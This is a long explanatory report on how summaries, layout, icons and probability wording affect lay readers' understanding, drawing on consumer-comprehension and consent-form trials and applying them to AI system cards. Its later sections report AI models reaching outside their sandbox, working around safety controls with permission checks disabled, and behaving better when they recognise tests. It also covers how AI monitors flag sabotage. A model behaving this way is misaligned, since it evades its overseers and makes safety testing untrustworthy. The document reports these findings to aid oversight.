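A writer can also shorten a document, put a summary on top or change the layout without rewording the text. Trials with contracts, privacy policies and consent forms suggest that readers learn more of what a summary contains, but sometimes less of what it leaves out. Shortening a document mainly saves time. Icons alone have shown no clear benefit, and in one trial they lowered scores.

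Tests of shorter documents, summaries and icons gave less encouraging results than earlier research had suggested. The literature review in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019) listed shortening, summary tables, layered text, explanations at the moment of need and icons among the promising ways to raise comprehension. The team tested all of these in five experiments that accompanied its room-sharing trial. As in that trial, participants knew that questions would follow and earned a little money for right answers. The control versions imitated what companies already used but were often shorter, because very long terms might have made people drop out.

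Comprehension was the main outcome in four of the five experiments. The table converts the scores on their eight questions into percentage points.

| Text, with the control group's score | Change to the text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes shop's terms, behind a link (42%) | Full terms in a scrolling box | +11.0 |
| | Four key terms with icons | +14.4 |
| | Four key terms as questions and answers | +15.2 |
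| Price-comparison site's privacy policy (42%) | Key points under headings to click | −1.8, not significant |
| | Pop-up explanations while typing | +3.7 |
| | Key points in boxes with icons | +2.9 |
| Social media privacy policy (39%) | Icons throughout | −3.1 |
| | Examples about a character called Sam | −0.6, not significant |
| | Boxes for opting in and out | −1.9, not significant |
| Mobile phone contract (56%) | Half the words | +0.5, not significant |
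| | Half the words, with emoji | +1.1, not significant |
| | Half the words, with a summary table | +1.3, not significant |

The Behavioural Insights Team mostly reports these differences as percentages of the control group's score, which makes them look larger. For example, a rise of 14.4 points from 42% is reported as a 34% rise.

### Text on the page and text behind a link

The largest gains came from an experiment in which 1,812 participants used an online checkout. In the control version, participants could follow a link to the terms and conditions or simply tick a box to agree. Showing four key terms on the checkout page itself raised scores by 34% when the terms had icons, and by 36% when they were written as questions and answers. Both increases amounted to more than one extra correct answer out of eight.

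Another group saw the full, unedited terms in a scrolling box above the tick box instead of a summary, and their scores rose by 26%. This was about three quarters of the gain from the summaries, so much of the benefit probably came from showing any relevant text to people who would not have clicked to read it. The summaries helped further mostly on questions about the four terms they displayed, where scores were 81% higher than in the control group.

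In another experiment, the Behavioural Insights Team tested ways to get people to open the privacy policy on a shopping site's sign-up page. About 16% of the control group opened it. Adding a green tag reading "5 min read" and a sentence saying the same thing raised that to about 33%. A warning that this was the last chance to read the policy before signing up raised it to about 23%. Addressing people by their first name and telling them they were in control of their data raised it to about 20%, a difference that might be due to chance.

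Scores on the policy did not follow the same order. They rose most, by 22%, in the group that saw their first names, and by only 13.7% in the group that saw the five-minute tag. The extra openers can't explain the 22%, because even if each of those four people in every hundred had gone from no right answers to eight, the average would have risen by only about 0.3 of a question. Scores also differed between groups among the 1,401 people who never opened the policy, although nothing in the invitations could have helped them answer. The researchers could not tell whether this was chance or whether the invitations had drawn different kinds of people to the policy. The doubling in openings is convincing, but the scores are not much use.

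An accurate reading-time tag on a system card would be less inviting. A 200-page card takes more than four hours to read, at 300 words a page and 240 words a minute. The researchers wondered whether a three-hour tag would backfire. But a developer could put a five-minute tag on an executive summary of about 1,200 words.

### Pop-ups, layers and icons

Many privacy notices are layered, which means they show a short list of headings and reveal the text under each one when the reader clicks. The Behavioural Insights Team tested this format on a price-comparison site where 1,867 participants looked for cat insurance. The control group saw a paragraph of key points at the bottom of the page. Participants with the layered version had to click seven times to see the same information, and their scores were 4.2% lower. That difference could be due to chance, but the layered version showed no sign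 of the hoped-for improvement.

Explanations shown when people needed them did better. As participants typed in details about the cat and themselves, a box popped up to explain how the company would use each piece of information. Scores rose by 8.9%, but the improvement was clearest on four questions about terms that the boxes did not cover, where it was 10%. The researchers suggest that the pop-ups made people more careful in general. If so, the effect may not last, because a caseworker who sees an explanation beside every claim will probably be used to it by the second week.

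A third group of cat owners saw the key points in seven boxes with icons and scored 6.8% higher than the control group. They also trusted the company less and were less interested in using it, which a company might count as a failure but a regulator probably would not. The researchers suspect the cause was a pound sign, which made it plain that the company could earn money from people's data.

Icons had the opposite effect on comprehension when the same 1,867 people read a longer document, a 1,900-word privacy policy for a fictitious social media platform. Icons beside the headings, in the table of contents and next to some of the main concepts lowered scores by 7.7%. Short stories about how the policy would affect a user called Sam made no difference. Neither did boxes that let readers opt in or out while reading, even on questions about those choices. The researchers' explanation is that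 the policy had already overloaded people and the additions gave them more to take in.

These results are easier to reconcile if the icons themselves contribute little. Where versions with icons scored higher, the designers had also selected a few terms or broken up a paragraph. The phone-contract experiment came closest to isolating the effect of the pictures, because it compared a shortened contract with the same contract plus emoji. The two groups' average scores differed by 0.04 of a question. A developer who wants to make a system card more accessible has little reason to start by commissioning icons.

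### Half the words, and a summary on top

The phone-contract experiment matters most for AI documents because it tested both obvious remedies for length. The participants in the room-sharing trial also read the terms of a pay-monthly mobile contract. One group read the original, which had 1,440 words and takes about five and a half minutes to read. For the other three groups, the Behavioural Insights Team cut redundant points and unnecessary words to bring it down to about 700 words, or three minutes' reading.

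Readers of the original contract answered 4.47 of the eight questions correctly on average. Readers of the shortened contract scored 0.043 of a question higher after adjustment (standard error 0.115, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.27), so the largest plausible gain is just over three percentage points. Shortening the contract did not measurably improve understanding, but people learned about as much in roughly half the time, which would help an aide with several system cards to read.

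Readers of the shortened contract were also significantly more confident that they had understood it. On average they had almost no reason to be.

The last group saw the shortened contract with a seven-point summary table above it. Their overall score was not significantly different from the control group's either. The table answered five of the eight questions, and the group scored 7.3% higher on those five but 6.9% lower on the other three. Both differences were statistically significant, but these were secondary analyses, and the researchers warn that making many comparisons increases the risk of a false positive. The figures imply that readers gained, on average, about a fifth of a question on the terms in the table and lost about a tenth of a question on the rest.

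The loss occurred even though the full shortened terms were on the same page, directly below the table. Presumably some people read the table carefully and then skimmed or skipped the terms. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people who received a short summary with a standard consent form routinely ignored the form. The worked examples in the room-sharing trial may also have drawn attention away from the other terms, since scores on the terms without an example fell slightly, though not significantly.

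At the T-shirt checkout, by contrast, the summaries did not reduce understanding of the terms they omitted, and scores on those terms rose by 7.7% with the question-and-answer version. This is probably because the full terms were behind a link that most people would have ignored anyway, so the summary replaced little reading. People reading the phone contract had the full text in front of them and a reason to read it.

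The harm from a summary depends on what its readers would otherwise have read. Someone who would never open a system card can only gain from a one-page summary, but a legislator's aide who reads the summary instead of the relevant chapters may learn less about whatever it omits.

### Who chooses what goes in

A developer's summary might report that a model did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, but not mention that the model often seemed to recognise the tests, which appears only on page 140. The phone-contract result suggests that some readers would learn the finding better, but its main limitation worse, than if they had received no summary. They might also think better of the developer. Participants who saw the summary table were the most confident group, and they trusted the phone company more than the control group did. But across all groups, people who scored higher tended to trust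 the company less.

These omissions can be made in good faith. Anyone who writes a summary has to leave out most of the document, and a specialist may omit a limitation because every other specialist already knows it. But a developer has an obvious interest in which points are included, and omissions can mislead readers even when every sentence is true. A sensible rule would be to start from the decision the reader faces and include any limitation that could change it. On the developer's imaginary card, that would mean putting the sentence from page 140 beside the test result.

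Readers can help choose what a shorter document should include. Krishnamurti and Argo asked potential trial participants which information in a consent form was most relevant to them, and wrote a shorter form based on the answers. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a trial with 118 patients with severe asthma found that the new forms were 86% shorter, just as well understood and more engaging. This method will probably work less well for system cards, because lay readers know less about the risks of AI than patients know about side effects. An aide who has never heard of sandbagging, for example, won't ask for a paragraph on it. Someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the product would have to add what lay readers don't know to request.

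A test of the summary also needs questions about what the summary leaves out. If the phone-contract researchers had asked only the five questions the table answered, they would have reported a success.

A committee that circulates a summary and asks whether everyone found it clear will learn very little about what anyone understood. In the cat-insurance experiment, the Behavioural Insights Team found almost no correlation (0.02) between readers' confidence and their comprehension scores. The correlation for the social media policy was only slightly higher, at 0.12. These readers had seen a policy for a few minutes and had never used the product, so experienced staff may judge their own understanding better.

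### How short can a consent form be?

Cutting the redundant half of the phone contract did not reduce understanding. Much deeper cuts can remove information that readers need, as Emanuel and colleagues found when they compared three forms describing the same stroke-prevention trial. A drug company had used the long form with real patients. The researchers and a health-literacy firm shortened and simplified it to make the medium form, and they adapted the short form from a summary template that the US Food and Drug Administration had drafted in 2024.

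| | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average score on 14 questions | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Correctly named the most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The 334 participants were US adults who imagined they were patients, and they could not look back at the form when they answered. The medium form's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between the long and short forms was not.

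The medium form did 13.6 points better than the long one, but it also had simpler wording, tables of risks and a timeline of clinic visits, so length alone can't account for the difference. The medium and short forms are easier to compare because both had simple wording, tables and timelines, and their reading grades were less than one year apart. The medium form, which had room to explain more, still did ten points better than the short one.

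The two questions for which Emanuel and colleagues give detailed results support this interpretation. One was about the most common risk and the other about randomisation, the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. Readers of the short form got about half a question more right overall than readers of the long form, and these two questions account for about 0.4 of that gain. On the other twelve questions, the two groups did about equally well. Readers of the medium form gained about half a question on the same two topics and another 1.4 on the other twelve. More readers of the short form also said they wanted further information about the study's procedures (14.5%, compared with 2.9% for the long form).

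How informed readers felt barely reflected how much they had understood. More than nine in ten felt well informed whichever form they had read, but fewer than a third of those who read the long form could name the drug's most common risk.

The researchers had predicted that the medium form would do best, and they did not register the study in advance. The result also does not establish that 4,000 words is the right length for other kinds of document. A three-page system card that includes every important limitation might do better than a fourteen-page one that buries them. Designers of a short version need to check which questions its readers can no longer answer.

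The largest trial of consent forms found no difference between a concise form and a standard one. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, worked with 154 clinics in 21 countries that were recruiting patients with HIV for a treatment study. Half the clinics used a standard form of 5,927 words, and half used a concise one of 1,821. Among 4,229 patients, the median score was 13 out of 16 with either form. With the standard form, 82.0% of patients knew that chance would decide their treatment, compared with 80.2% with the concise one.

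Staff also explained the study to those patients, which usually took an hour or more at almost half the clinics, so the patients did not depend on the form. The concise form was also only about one school grade easier to read than the standard one, because sponsors and ethics committees had resisted further simplification. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from a better form for someone reading alone, which is how most people will read a system card. It does indicate that talking with an informed person can make a document's length matter much less.

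Grady and colleagues also found that 86% of patients understood randomisation at clinics that always posted the form to them before the visit, compared with 78% at other clinics. The researchers did not assign clinics to post the form, so the difference may have arisen because well-run clinics were more likely both to post it and to help patients understand the trial. Posting a document early is still cheap enough to be worth trying.

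*Comprehension and Informed Consent*, a smaller study of 138 volunteers for a drug trial, compared a standard Pfizer form with a concise one and found similarly high comprehension with both (Medical Xpress, 2010). Across these trials, people who read shorter forms did not understand significantly less overall than people who read standard forms. Understanding clearly improved only where the designers also improved the explanations and kept the forms long enough to fit them.

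### Finding an answer in a privacy policy

Good layout seems to help most when readers already have a question. In a 2008 study, *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, McDonald, Reeder and colleagues gave 749 internet users a privacy policy and timed how long they took to answer questions about it. The policies came from six well-known companies, all renamed "Acme". Some people saw the ordinary policy, and others saw a standardised report written in short, uniform statements. For three of the companies, some people saw a layered version, which had a one-screen overview that linked to the full policy.

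Disney's ordinary policy was thirteen pages long, and the link for leaving its marketing list was in the middle of a paragraph halfway through, with no heading. Only 33% of readers answered correctly when asked whether there was such a link, which is what they would have scored by guessing among the three options. With the standardised report, 85% answered correctly, and they took two minutes less.

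People answered questions faster with the layered policies than with ordinary ones, but less accurately when the overview left out the topic. IBM's overview mentioned that users could turn off cookies but did not state directly that the site used them. When asked whether it did, 69% of people with the layered policy answered correctly, compared with 86% of those with the full text. McDonald and colleagues concluded that few readers went beyond the first screen. This is the same problem as with the phone contract, even though people here had a specific question to answer and the full policy was one click away.

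A later study tested a standardised table modelled on food nutrition labels. IGERT's *Standardized format for privacy policies*, a summary from a US research-training programme, describes an online experiment in which 789 people used this table, a shorter table, a short standardised text, an ordinary full-length policy or a layered policy. The standardised formats significantly improved accuracy in finding information, speed and enjoyment. The summary does not give the size of these improvements.

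Both studies mainly tested whether readers could find a fact, which is the easiest of the outcomes an overseer needs. A table with fixed headings suits this task because readers know where to look and can see when an entry is missing. Such a table should help a regulator compare ten companies on the same point, but it does less to help someone understand what an entry means.

### A privacy notice that people had no reason to read

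An experiment at the University of Chicago produced much bleaker results. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) hired a market research firm to run a survey about risky sexual behaviour. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, the survey's stated purpose was to support the development of treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Its real purpose was to test the privacy notice that came before the questions.

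The notice described an alarming policy in which the researchers would sell people's answers, give them to insurance companies and make little effort to keep them secure. Each respondent saw one of six versions, which described the same policy but followed the usual recommendations to different degrees, such as clear titles, concrete examples, active wording, sensible organisation and a readable font. One version followed all the recommendations and another followed none. A control group saw a blank screen.

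Ben-Shahar and Chilton also tested a warning box. Such labels are meant to tell people only about the practices they would least expect, according to the working-paper abstract in Public Citizen's *Ben-Shahar & Chilton Study Finds Simplifying Privacy Disclosures Doesn’t Help*. If length stops people from reading, a box like that should have the best chance of working.

The simplified formats had little or no effect on how well people understood the notice, how much sensitive information they were willing to share or what rights they expected to have. People were satisfied with the policy, including those who had seen a blank screen.

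The blank screen is the best clue to what happened. Readers who understood that an insurance company would receive their sexual history should have been less satisfied than people who had read nothing. Ben-Shahar (2017), in testimony to Congress titled *The Failure of Transparency*, gave the simplest explanation: people did not read the warning in any format. If so, the experiment is strong evidence that better formatting doesn't get people to read a notice when they are trying to do something else. It is much weaker evidence about whether formatting helps those who do read.

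Ben-Shahar had already published a book arguing that disclosure rules fail, and the two researchers worried that colleagues would distrust a result that agreed with it. They therefore circulated a draft of the paper before collecting any data, which made it hard for them to adjust the analysis afterwards to suit their views. Circulating the draft did not ensure that they had chosen a fair test, although a notice that people click past on the way to a survey is realistic.

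Ben-Shahar's warning box also resembled a nutrition label, but the survey respondents who saw it had less reason to read it than participants in the nutrition-label study. Participants in the label study had to find information in the policy, while the survey respondents had come to answer questions about something else and did not need the notice to do so. The Behavioural Insights Team also gave its participants a reason to read, by telling them that questions would follow and paying for right answers. Its results, like those of the label study, show how a format can help people who are trying to learn from it.

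An aide preparing for a hearing is in a similar position to those participants, so a well-organised system card could help. A chatbot user is more like the survey respondents, and a shorter or boxed notice may not help someone who is looking at the answer above it.

Even careful reading may not be enough when people already have a firm idea of what a document must mean. In another experiment, described by the University of Chicago Law School, Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler showed 1,441 Americans excerpts from Facebook's policy on facial recognition and Google's on the automated analysis of email. Some people read older, vague wording, and others read current wording that described the practices explicitly. Evidence suggested that they had read closely, but the two groups' views did not differ. Many people thought they had agreed to practices they considered highly intrusive, even when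 the wording was too vague for a lawyer to conclude that they had.

Strahilevitz's explanation was that lay readers combine a text with their own experience and beliefs, including the belief that companies are probably allowed to do such things. A benefits claimant could make the same assumption about an office that uses AI, and so read a short, clear notice of their right to have a person review the decision and still think the computer's answer was final. For that reader, adding a sentence that corrects the assumption would probably help more than cutting one.

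## What do lay readers understand by "low risk"?

Readers can understand every word of a short, plain sentence and still learn very little about the size of a risk. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic writes of alignment risk, "we now assess the risk of catastrophic harm as low rather than very low". If a legislator asked two aides who had read that sentence how likely catastrophic harm was, one might answer one in ten and the other one in a million, and both answers would be consistent with the wording.

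Neither the executive summary nor the card's detailed section on alignment risk attaches a number to "low" or "very low". Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain, though it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Most readers would presumably conclude instead that the danger itself had grown. The new rating first appeared in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), and most news coverage of that document led with it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

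In an April risk update on an earlier model, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company kept the label even though it thought the risk had risen, then changed it four months later mainly because it was less sure. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses these labels inconsistently. It rates three kinds of catastrophic risk as "very low" and a fourth as "low", then sums up all four as "low".

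"Risk" is ambiguous too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, points out that the August report uses the word to mean expected harm after safeguards. Expected harm is the chance of an event multiplied by the damage. A one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths both come to 1,000 expected deaths, so they are equal risks in this sense. A lay reader who hears "low risk" probably thinks only of the chance.

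Outside reviewers can agree that a risk is "low" but have a different probability in mind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR endorsed "low" for catastrophic risks from the models covered in the August report. If METR meant one in a thousand and Anthropic meant one in a hundred thousand, the endorsement would read the same. An aide looking elsewhere for a number might find CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) and wrongly take 10% as the company's idea of low. The researcher was giving a personal estimate for AI in general, whereas the rating covers Anthropic's current models.

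### What readers made of "very unlikely"

Climate scientists have had this problem for longer. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, officially defines its probability words. "Very unlikely" means a chance below 10%, "unlikely" below 33%, "likely" above 66% and "very likely" above 90%. Most readers of a headline finding never see the table that contains these definitions.

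Budescu, Broomell and Por, in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, asked 223 volunteers what probabilities sentences from an IPCC report conveyed. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they could consult the definitions. Defining the terms in an appendix is therefore a weak remedy, and glossaries likewise failed to help readers of psychology summaries.

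The team later repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages (Budescu, Por and colleagues, *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). Lay readers everywhere tended to give probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, reading "very likely" as less likely than it was and "very unlikely" as more likely. About 10,000 people took part, and only 27% read the terms as the IPCC meant them, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*. Printing the numerical range beside the word raised that to 40%.

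That is a gain of 13 percentage points from adding a few characters, and the pattern held across languages. But six in ten still gave the term a different meaning, even though the page defined it. According to FERN, one of the researchers suggested that people's opinions influence how they interpret what they read. If so, an aide who thinks fears about AI are hype and one who expects disaster could take "low (below 1%)" to mean different probabilities.

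Readers' tendency to interpret a risk as closer to 50% than the writer intended matters most for rare events. If a developer uses "very low" to mean one in 100,000 and a reader takes it as 15%, the reader's estimate is 15,000 times too high. Someone who reads a 95% chance as 80% is off by about the same number of percentage points, but would probably still act on the warning.

A British study shows how large the overestimate can be. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) asked 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol, to estimate their chances of two side effects. Some patients saw the risk described in the words that European guidelines recommended for leaflets, and others saw it as a percentage.

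| Side effect | Actual rate | Average estimate after the word | Average estimate after the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constipation ("common") | 2.5% | 34.2% | 8.1% |
| Pancreatitis ("rare") | 0.04% | 18% | 2.1% |

Patients who read "rare" overestimated the risk of pancreatitis about 450-fold. Those who read "0.04%" still overestimated it about 50-fold, although a few very high guesses can raise an average like this. Perhaps people find it hard to believe that a leaflet would mention something so unlikely, and they might react the same way when a system card mentions a catastrophe.

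Researchers have proposed two improvements to the IPCC's method. Budescu (2016) advised the panel to print a range beside each word and let authors narrow it where the data allowed. For example, "likely" might have a default range of 60% to 85%, which authors could narrow to 65% to 75%. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead derived the ranges from how people already used the words. Readers understood the resulting scales better than the official ones. Using this method for AI risks might show that "low" is the wrong word. If legislators typically take "low" to mean 5% or 10%, a developer that means one in 10,000 can't correct the misunderstanding by defining the word in a footnote.

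### Relative changes, percentages and frequencies

A number can also mislead readers, depending on its form. In the February report, Anthropic defines a very large increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as a proportional rise of 50% or more, with no starting probability beside it. A 50% rise would take a chance of one in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, an increase of 0.005 percentage points, but it would take a 10% chance to 15%, an increase of 5 points.

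Relative figures tend to make an effect look larger than absolute ones do. In *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk*, Malenka, Baron and colleagues (1993) gave 470 patients a hypothetical choice between two equally effective drugs, one with its benefit described in relative terms and the other in absolute terms. About 57% chose the drug with the relative figure and 15% the one with the absolute figure. Only about 16% were correctly indifferent, and the rest couldn't decide.

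*Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011), a Cochrane review of 35 studies, also found that, on average, people rated relative risk reductions as larger and more persuasive than absolute ones, but understood the two about equally well. A comprehension test alone might therefore miss this bias, because a reader can correctly report a "50% rise" and still be far too alarmed by it.

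Whether to use percentages ("3%") or frequencies ("30 in 1,000") depends on the task. The Cochrane review found that frequencies were easier to understand when people had to work out what a positive test result meant. Overseers face the same problem when an AI monitor flags suspicious behaviour. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 records of a model's work contain sabotage, and the monitor flags 9 of those along with 1% of the harmless records. Only 9 of its about 109 flags are then real, but few people could work that out from "a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate".

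Frequencies have no such advantage for simply stating a risk. *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment* (Woloshin and Schwartz, 2011) reports a trial that randomly assigned 2,944 US adults to tables in one of five formats. Readers who saw percentages answered an average of 13.8 of 18 questions correctly, compared with 13.1 for those who saw frequencies whose denominator changed from row to row. On one question about the difference between two risks, 72% of readers who saw percentages answered correctly, compared with only 43% of those who saw frequencies out of 1,000. About a quarter of the percentage group still got fewer than 13 answers right, the researchers' pass mark.

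### The drug facts box

Schwartz and Woloshin's best-known format is the drug facts box, a short table that gives the chance of each benefit and side effect for people who take a drug and for similar people who don't. With Welch, they tested it in two randomised trials, reported in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009). Participants saw real drug advertisements, with the usual page of small print in the control groups and a drug facts box in its place in the other groups.

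The first trial, with 231 US adults, compared two heartburn drugs, one of which worked much better. Of those who saw the box, 70% recognised this, compared with 8% of the control group. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68% of people with the box and 31% without it chose the better one. In the second trial, with 219 adults, 72% of people with the box correctly gave the absolute benefit of a statin, compared with 9% of the control group. Most of the control group overestimated the benefit, 65% by a factor of ten or more.

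These gains are far larger than almost any from plainer wording, largely because drug advertisements usually left out how well the drug worked, so the control group had little chance of getting the number right. The trials are good evidence for giving readers the missing figures in a simple table, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the table and how much from the figures. A developer that copied the layout but filled it with "low" and "very low" would leave out the figures, which are the more important part.

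### Rewriting "3.1% of scenarios"

AI developers publish numbers for many individual tests, and the box suggests how to present them. Help Net Security (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Anthropic's new model used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. A sandbox is a closed computing environment meant to limit what a model can reach. An aide who reads only "3.1% of scenarios" can't tell what a scenario is or whether the figure is good.

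A version for lay readers could begin with a small table:

| Model | Went outside the sandbox in the test | Out of every 1,000 test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (earlier) | 39% | 390 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 33 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (new) | 3.1% | 31 |

The text below the table might read:

> Anthropic gave each model tasks in a closed computing environment that the company had deliberately made easier to escape. The table shows the share of these tests in which the model used files, passwords or similar credentials from outside. The figures do not measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The new model was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

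The table uses percentages because they did well in Woloshin and Schwartz's trial, and adds frequencies because the writer then has to name what is being counted. Every frequency is out of 1,000. The table shows a large improvement over Mythos 5 and almost none over Opus 5.5. A press release could accurately describe the first as a 92% reduction, but readers would need the 39% and 3.1% figures to judge it.

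The caption should also give the number of scenarios Anthropic ran. If the 3.1% came from 3 scenarios out of 97, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. If it came from 31 out of 1,000, the range would be about 2% to 4%. In either case, the difference between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be due to chance. Writing "31 in 1,000" for a sample of 97 would make the result look more precise than it was.

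The most likely mistake is to conclude that the model misbehaves in about one of every 32 ordinary tasks. People often misunderstand what a percentage is a percentage of. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked pedestrians in five cities what that forecast meant. The standard meaning is that it rains on three out of ten days with such conditions. New York was the only city where most people chose it. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the idea that it would rain for 30% of the time, even though they had heard such numbers far more often than any legislator has heard sandbox results.

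The September card contains a figure from real use, although for an earlier model and different behaviour. In fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls or launching helper programs with permission checks disabled. This rate can't be meaningfully compared with the 3.1% from tests, because a completion is one output from a model, while a single test scenario may contain many, and the real-use figure includes only what the monitoring caught. A reader who divides one by the other might wrongly conclude that tests exaggerate the problem 310-fold. A tiny rate can also mean many events. At one in 10,000, ten million completions would contain 1,000 cases.

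Some readers will make the opposite mistake and treat the test result as the worst case, because the company weakened the sandbox on purpose. But a model may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested. The caption should keep both warnings, even though an editor shortening it would probably cut them first.

### Numbers for an event that has never happened

Anthropic can count sandbox escapes but not global catastrophes, and many specialists would object that any figure for the risk of a catastrophe is false precision. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

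A little arithmetic shows why a clean record doesn't help much. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest annual risk that the record can't rule out at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After three safe years, *p* is 63%. Bringing it down to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 safe years. Any smaller estimate has to rest on an argument about how the models work and how well the safeguards would hold.

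Even where scientists have plenty of data, the meaning of their probabilities can be unclear. The IPCC draws on two schools of statistics, one of which treats probability as a long-run frequency and the other as a degree of belief. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) argues that the IPCC's likelihood terms therefore fit neither interpretation and express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis according to some method of scoring. An AI developer's probability estimate would have a weaker basis still, but a legislator might trust it as much as a weather forecast.

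These are good reasons not to print "0.03%" in a system card, but weaker reasons to print "low" instead. A developer that moves a risk from "very low" to "low" has already placed it on a scale, and readers will guess at numbers if the developer gives none. The studies of climate terms and side effects suggest those guesses will often be much too high.

One alternative is to give a wide range, such as "between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 a year", which shows a hundredfold uncertainty but still rules out 10%. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) puts the likelihood of many emergencies into five broad bands, the lowest of which is below 0.2%. The IPCC's vocabulary would be too coarse for this purpose, since even its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from zero to 1%. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van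 der Bles et al., 2020) reported five experiments with 5,780 people, in which numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly and vague verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more. This offers some reassurance to developers who fear that a wide range would make people trust them less. However, the experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, and people may react less calmly to a range for the end of civilisation.

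Developers can also state their confidence separately from the size of the risk. The IPCC has one set of terms for likelihood and another for confidence, which depends on how good and how consistent the evidence is. Anthropic came close to this in the February report when it rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". The September sentence could have read, "Our best estimate is still very low, but we are less sure of it than we were." An aide who read that would know to ask about the incidents.

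Some would replace figures with reasons. Anthropic structured the misalignment section of the August report this way, as a chain of claims with supporting arguments. The report says that hidden and severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour widely is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Readers can challenge each claim separately, which they can't do with a bare percentage, but this format doesn't ensure that the evidence supports the claims well.

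But to judge the overall risk, readers have to combine the claims, and they may assign very different numbers to the same words. One reader might take "very unlikely" as 10% and "somewhat likely" as 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that the safeguards fail and a combined probability of 4%. Another might take "very unlikely" as 0.1% and, with the same 40%, arrive at 0.04%. Both have followed the argument, but their estimates differ by a factor of 100. Reasons therefore work better with at least a rough upper limit, such as "we would not call this risk low if we thought it was above one in 1,000 a year". The developer only has to say what it means by "low" and doesn't have to measure the probability of a catastrophe.

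## Do explanations help lay people predict an AI system?

Software usually generates a new model explanation for each decision, whereas specialists write a system card or consent form for many readers at once. In experiments, these explanations have helped some lay people predict what a system will do, but the gains have often been modest and sometimes absent. The explanations have more reliably made people feel that they understand the system. Readers also tend to draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Pointing this out and then giving them the information they wanted seems to help.

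### Three explanations of one refused loan

Suppose Dana applies for a loan. The bank's AI system scores every application from 0 to 100, and the bank approves those that score at least 50. The average applicant scores 55, but Dana scores 40, so the bank turns her down.

A feature-importance explanation lists how much each input counted towards this score. Dana's starts from the average and adds or subtracts the effect of each input:

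55 (average) − 12 (four existing loans) − 6 (one missed payment) + 3 (income) = 40

SHAP, a widely used method, produces lists like this one. It divides the gap between Dana's score and the average among the factors listed, using a formula that game theorists devised for sharing a team's winnings among its players. Dana can correctly conclude that her existing loans counted most and that they lowered her score. The −12 compares her four loans with what applicants typically have, and doesn't show what her score would be with three loans, or one, or none. The list therefore doesn't support another conclusion she may draw, that she should pay off as many loans as she can.

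For that she needs a chart of how the score varies with one input while everything else about her application stays the same. Researchers call this an individual conditional expectation curve. Dana's curve for existing loans has these values:

| Existing loans | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's score | 37 | 50 | 56 | 49 | 40 | 33 |

If she paid off two loans, she would score 56 and the bank would approve her. If she paid off all four, she would score 37, which is lower than her current score. Perhaps few people without loans in the system's training data had a record of repaying one.

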